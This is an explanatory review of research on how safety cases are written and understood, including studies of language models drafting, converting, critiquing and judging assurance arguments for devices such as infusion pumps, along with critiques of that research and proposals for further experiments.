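Safety standards are long and hard to read, so de la Vara and Ayora (2016) tested whether diagrams of the standards' requirements would help. In a pilot with 15 undergraduates, understanding was 2 percent better with diagrams than with text, but efficiency was 24 percent lower. In a later experiment with 16 undergraduates, understanding was 17 percent better and efficiency 15 percent higher with diagrams, but neither difference was statistically significant. With so few students, chance could explain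 why efficiency fell in the pilot and rose in the later experiment.

*Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (2024) tested diagrams that show attacks on a system and the defences against them. The 25 participants were students and academics in computing, and 20 had no training in the notation. On average they answered about 77 percent of the questions correctly, and they had more trouble applying the diagrams than understanding the symbols. The score shows that untrained readers can follow such a diagram, but it does not show that they would have done worse with prose.

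In the Aspen trial, too, reading the diagrams was easier than spotting the false assumption, so a course that teaches only the notation would probably leave out the harder part of the work.

### Comparing developers with safety engineers

The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* lists cases "produced by the wrong people" as one risk of the method. None of these studies measured who the right people are. Cheng and colleagues interviewed two developers and two safety analysts but did not compare their work. Kuramitsu's team had no safety engineer, and the developers of 3dfim+ did not write its safety case. The studies also did not include AI training teams. There may be few to study, since the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes the industry's use of safety cases as inconsistent.

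An experiment could make the comparison directly. The participants would all write a safety case for the same kind of infusion pump, from the same requirements, in two days. They would differ in their background and preparation:

| Participants | Preparation |
|---|---|
| 40 programmers | A week building the pump's software |
| 40 programmers | None |
| 40 programmers | A two-day course in hazard analysis |
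| 40 safety engineers | None |

The researchers would randomly assign the 120 programmers to their groups. Each builder would write about their own program, and everyone else would receive a builder's program. Half of each group would use GSN and half would write prose.

Beforehand, the researchers would plant faults in the documents. One would be a missing requirement, similar to the absent limit on the analgesia pump's background flow but not that same one, because participants could look it up. Others might be a test report for the wrong software version and a false statement about an alarm. Reviewers who didn't know who had written each case would count the faults the author had found and the false claims that remained. Each participant would then review a case with planted faults, since someone who writes good safety cases may not be good at reviewing them.

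The programmers with no preparation would be the baseline. Comparing them with the builders would show whether knowledge of the code outweighs the bias that comes from having written it, and comparing them with the programmers who took the course would show the effect of two days of training. The comparison with safety engineers would be less certain, because researchers cannot assign people to professions at random and the engineers might also be older or more experienced.

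An experiment with 40 people in each group can reliably detect only large differences. If 70 percent of safety engineers and 40 percent of unprepared programmers found the missing requirement, the experiment would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the figures were 50 and 40 percent, each group would need nearly 400 people for the same chance.

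Even the smaller version would take about 600 working days, not counting reviewing. Students would be cheaper, but they have neither a programmer's experience nor a safety engineer's. Most real projects also last much longer than a week of building, so the builders would know their software less well, and be less attached to it, than a developer who had worked on it for years.

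## Language models that draft and review safety cases

A programmer who has to write a safety case can take a course, hire a safety engineer or ask a language model, which is usually the quickest and cheapest option. Language models appeal to makers of medical devices because safety experts are scarce, small companies struggle with the cost, and much of the work is reading and writing documents (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, 2026). In one survey the paper cites, 91 percent of respondents named certification costs as a reason for withdrawing products from the EU market. Some vendors claim that AI can cut certification work by 60 to 80 percent, according to *The Competence Shadow* (2026).

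Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, 14 of them about assurance cases or defeaters. Nine of the 14 relied mainly on a carefully worded prompt. Across safety engineering more broadly, researchers who used this approach often found that the models missed rare hazards, repeated themselves and left assumptions unstated.

### Drafting claims from a company's documents

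Catalink, a small company, makes a system of sensors and cameras for detecting wildfires in rural areas. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the company has to assess the product's security itself. The relevant facts are scattered across design documents, test reports and internal records, and a company this small may have nobody who knows which facts count as evidence.

Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, used Qwen3-Coder in an agent that drafts assurance cases. Given one legal requirement and a short description of the product, the agent searched the company's documents, refined its searches as it went, and wrote an argument in the claims-arguments-evidence form. The model ran on local computers, so the documents stayed private.

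The agent wrote 70 assurance cases covering seven requirements. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in them, 307 (86 percent) cited a source. Ikhwantri and colleagues say that this percentage measures whether evidence can be traced to a source, not whether it is correct. The other 49 pieces may still be useful because they can show the company where its documentation has gaps.

The researchers also trained a smaller model to judge whether one piece of text supports another. It was right on 21 of 24 items (88 percent) from an outside auditor's records. Catalink's product owner, who was also one of the researchers, then checked a sample of its judgements and accepted only 42 percent as technically correct. A second language model accepted 25 percent. The product owner could also answer "unsure", which may explain part of the gap between 88 and 42 percent. The researchers report no expert rating of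 the 70 arguments as a whole, so we don't know whether an auditor would find them convincing.

Earlier experiments compared drafts with published safety cases. In *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sivakumar (2024) found that GPT-4's drafts were very similar in meaning to the published versions but only moderately accurate. GPT-4 is now old, but the result is a warning that a draft can resemble a good safety case and still be wrong.

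### Filling patterns and converting text

Filling in an argument pattern should be easier, because people have already worked out the structure. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that gives GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo a pattern written as formal rules and information about a particular system. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, summarise the results as "relatively good" but not sufficient to certify a critical system without human help. Newer models will probably do better, but they could still fill every blank in the infusion pump's pattern and omit the background flow if that danger was missing from the documents they received.

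*SmartGSN* (2024) presents an online tool that fills patterns in this way and also converts between text and GSN diagrams. Converting sounds like a clerical task, but it can change what a claim means. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, tested this with 285 anonymised claims from real safety cases. Gemini Pro, a Google model, reduced each claim to a subject, a verb and an object so that logic software could use it, then turned the result back into English. Comparing the two English versions gave these results:

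| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Small differences, same meaning | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning altered or lost | 36 | 13% |

In one case, "internal and external non-nominal conditions" was shortened to "non-nominal conditions". An author who didn't notice might collect evidence about only the internal or only the external conditions.

Translating back into English doesn't catch every error. One of the 285 claims was just a title, "Threat assessment by system architecture", so the model had to supply a verb. If it wrongly chose "is adequate" instead of "is performed", the English version would repeat the mistake and look consistent. The two differ because a team can perform an assessment badly. Bloomfield sees a benefit in this difficulty, since a claim that is hard to convert probably needs attention anyway.

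### Finding defeaters

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes practical experience with asking models for defeaters. It draws on a 2024 experiment that produced 171 defeaters for two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. One defeater was that the collider's argument relied entirely on a single system to detect beam loss and assumed that its warnings would always come in time. Engineers can investigate a doubt that specific. Another was that the car's radar and machine learning were "uncertain", with no indication of which claim this affected.

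Two safety experts scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it explained what was wrong, where, and why. Rohlinger and colleagues examined how far the experts agreed. On the "why" scores for the cruise control, they agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56 percent. But both experts gave mostly top marks, so chance alone would have produced about 57 percent agreement. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

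κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The highest of the six values was 0.44, for the "where" scores on the cruise control.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to predict the scores, using only the defeaters the experts had agreed on. It averaged 0.84 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Leaving out the disputed defeaters probably made the task easier. The scores measure how specific and reasonable a defeater sounds, so a high score doesn't show that the defeater describes a real fault. A team that keeps Defeater Cards could record on each card whether a model raised the doubt and, later, whether the doubt proved correct.

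Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters to the claims in a report from Hardens, a project on digital safety systems for nuclear plants. Many of the defeaters appeared on both lists, including doubts about the tools, the requirements and human error. He used the overlap to estimate the total number of defeaters, with a method biologists use to count fish. For example, if each model listed 40 defeaters and 23 were on both lists, the estimate would be 40 × 40 / 23, or about 70. Bloomfield calls this speculative. The method assumes that the lists are independent, but models trained on similar text tend to find and miss the same things, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

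Neither model found the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, although they found the general class it belonged to. An expert might be able to identify the specific fault from the class, but a developer without Bloomfield's experience might not.

### Judging a whole argument

*LLMs as Judges* tested four models on four published assurance cases, including the one for the analgesia pump. Each model reviewed each case against four criteria, using three styles of prompt, and repeated every review five times, for 960 reviews in all. The models also graded each case from 1 (flawless) to 5 (totally flawed).

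The average grades all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models agreed only about as often as chance would predict (a version of kappa for more than two judges ranged from −0.16 to 0.15). A developer would learn very little from one model's grade.

The written comments were more useful, especially when the prompt broke the review into steps. One of the researchers rated how informative they were, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). These are the averages for the criterion that asks whether a reader can connect each claim to its evidence:

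| Model | Short prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Steps and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.65 | 1.95 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.35 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.45 | 1.8 | 1.45 |

DeepSeek-R1, for instance, flagged that the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" in the pump's safety case had no supporting evidence. But all four models sometimes made things up, such as parts of the diagram that did not exist. The researchers had no complete list of the faults in each case, so they couldn't say what share the models found. The models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Newer ones may do much better, but a new test would need such a list to show that.

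### NASA's objections

Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, looked for scientific support for all this. The two NASA researchers found 14 works, eight of which described a test of how well the models performed. They thought the tests were poor:

- Some researchers quizzed a model about notation, but the answers are in manuals that anyone can read online.
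- Others checked whether a model could reproduce a human argument or its defeaters. The examples were older than the models, which might therefore have been repeating their training data.
- Those examples were small and came from academic papers, so they left out much of what real certification requires.

Graydon and Lehman concluded that there was no evidence that language models have an ability that would extend to full safety arguments in any field. They also showed how easily a fluent answer can be wrong. A Google search for safety cases for "PES", presumably meaning programmable electronic systems, returned an AI summary about how a safety case for personal protective equipment helps to keep a workplace healthy.

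Later studies address some of this criticism. Ikhwantri and colleagues used a company's private documents, and Bloomfield used real claims, so their results are less likely to come from memorised examples. But neither experiment produced a full safety case that a regulator had to accept or refuse. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose testing models on unpublished medical devices and comparing the output with experts' analyses.

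Graydon and Lehman also question the savings. They ask how much a company can save by "automating away some typing" if thinking is the hard part. Someone still has to supervise the model, which is a different job from writing the argument, and nobody knows how well people do it. They also suggest comparing models with simpler aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters. I think this is a good suggestion, because a checklist costs almost nothing and doesn't add made-up parts to a diagram.

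### Whether a draft replaces the thinking

Graydon and Lehman's most serious objection is that automation could hinder people from thinking a safety argument through and make it easier for them to skimp on that thinking. The brain-imaging case supports this objection. Its authors noticed that the program lacked a warning when they had to argue that users' data would be valid. A model could have written "The user's data satisfy the program's assumptions" in a second and cited the manual, and the authors might then never have asked how a user would know whether the data did.

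Bloomfield distinguishes the struggle that builds an author's understanding of the system from the struggle caused by long documents and awkward tools. Removing the second kind would have no downside, but the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, searching old test reports is tedious, but it is also how an author discovers that a test used the wrong version of the software.

*The Competence Shadow* proposes four ways in which AI output can weaken an engineer's own reasoning about safety, and argues that their effects multiply. If each one hypothetically left an engineer 90 percent as effective, all four would leave 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. The experiments above scored the models' writing but didn't test what the safety case's author understood afterwards, so they can't show how large the effect is. Graydon and Lehman want researchers to study this directly.

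Supporters can reply that a model may also make an author think more, by raising doubts the author missed. In Hawkins's infusion pump example, somebody had to remember that earlier pumps caused allergic reactions. A model asked for reasons to doubt the hazard log might well mention such reactions, even to a programmer who had never heard of them. Bloomfield found that discussing defeaters with a model helped understanding. He also found the process somewhat addictive, and warned that long lists of doubts can hide the important ones and replace real thought.

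This reply is convincing for defeaters but much less so for drafting, because a doubt gives the author something to investigate, whereas a finished paragraph suggests that the investigation is over. Developers without safety training have the most to gain from a list of doubts but are the least able to tell which ones matter. They should write their own list before reading the model's, so that they at least find out what they missed.

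In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) warn engineers against rejecting language models without good reason, as well as against relying on them too much. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) recommends deciding, for each piece of work, how the AI takes part and what evidence its output needs. If the evidence isn't good enough, the team should reject the output, use an agreed fallback or refer the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

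### A claim that reads well

When DeepSeek-R1 flagged the unsupported claim about overinfusion, it suggested adding evidence such as test results. Suppose a developer asks a model to do that, and it writes:

> The pump mitigates overinfusion by enforcing the drug library's volume limit at all times. The evidence is test report 14, in which the pump passed all 60 limit tests.

The example is invented. Report 14 exists, and the pump did pass all 60 tests. In each one, a tester ran the pump until it was close to the limit, asked for an extra dose and checked that the pump refused. A measure like the 86 percent above would count this evidence as properly cited. A reviewer should open the report and question the wording of the claim:

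| Words in the draft | What to ask | What the report shows |
|---|---|---|
| "overinfusion" | Which causes of an overdose did the tests cover? | Extra doses only, and not a syringe of the wrong concentration |
| "at all times" | Did any test continue after the pump refused a dose? | No, so nobody saw whether the background flow passed the limit |
| "the pump" | Which version did the team test? | Version 2.1, although the company is about to release 2.3 |
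| "passed" | What counted as a pass? | A refusal message on the screen, with no measurement of the fluid |

It also helps to ask whether all 60 tests could have passed if the claim were false. They could have, because the background flow might have taken the patient over the limit an hour later. The evidence supports a smaller claim, that version 2.1 displayed a refusal in 60 tests where an extra dose would have exceeded the limit. The developer can then see what still needs testing.

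A second model might have found these problems if it had received the test report. *LLMs as Judges* gave the models the text of each argument but not the documents behind it, so they could detect missing evidence but not check whether a cited report supported its claim.

### Instructions for coding agents

A coding agent, which can search and edit a project's files, could open the report itself. Derek Jones proposed using agents this way on the mailing list for the Trustable Software Framework (TSF), the method behind Codethink's operating system. Sam Thursfield had complained that people imported existing documents as claims without rewriting them. In one case, each step of a procedure became a claim that made no sense out of context. In *TSF process feedback, part 1*, Jones suggested writing a "skill", a set of instructions for an agent, that "guides people to produce the needed information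 and checks what is written".

Jones reported no trial of the idea on TSF. His evidence came from a hackathon for Hedera, a blockchain, where his team used ready-made skills and finished joint third despite knowing nothing about Hedera at the start. One skill checked the teams' entries. This shows that such instructions can help newcomers build working software quickly, but developers can't run a safety argument to see whether it works, as they can with a program.

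Two of the experiments above come closer to testing this. The step-by-step prompts in *LLMs as Judges* made the reviews much more informative. Ikhwantri and colleagues told their agent to base its claims on evidence, point out gaps and save nothing without the user's confirmation, but they didn't test what effect these instructions had.

A skill for TSF could instruct an agent to work out what would make each claim false, and to reject a citation to a whole file when citing one function would be enough. For example, if the claim is that only one file controls Foo's configuration, the agent could search the code for anywhere else Foo reads its settings. Jones says that evidence in software engineering is often unconnected with what people claim, so this check might catch a common fault.

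Codethink's team could test such a skill with little effort. They could give an agent a mix of old claims from the CTRL OS graph, some sound and some that reviewers later found to be badly supported, and count how many of each it questions. The sound claims are necessary because an agent that objected to everything would catch every bad claim but save reviewers no time.
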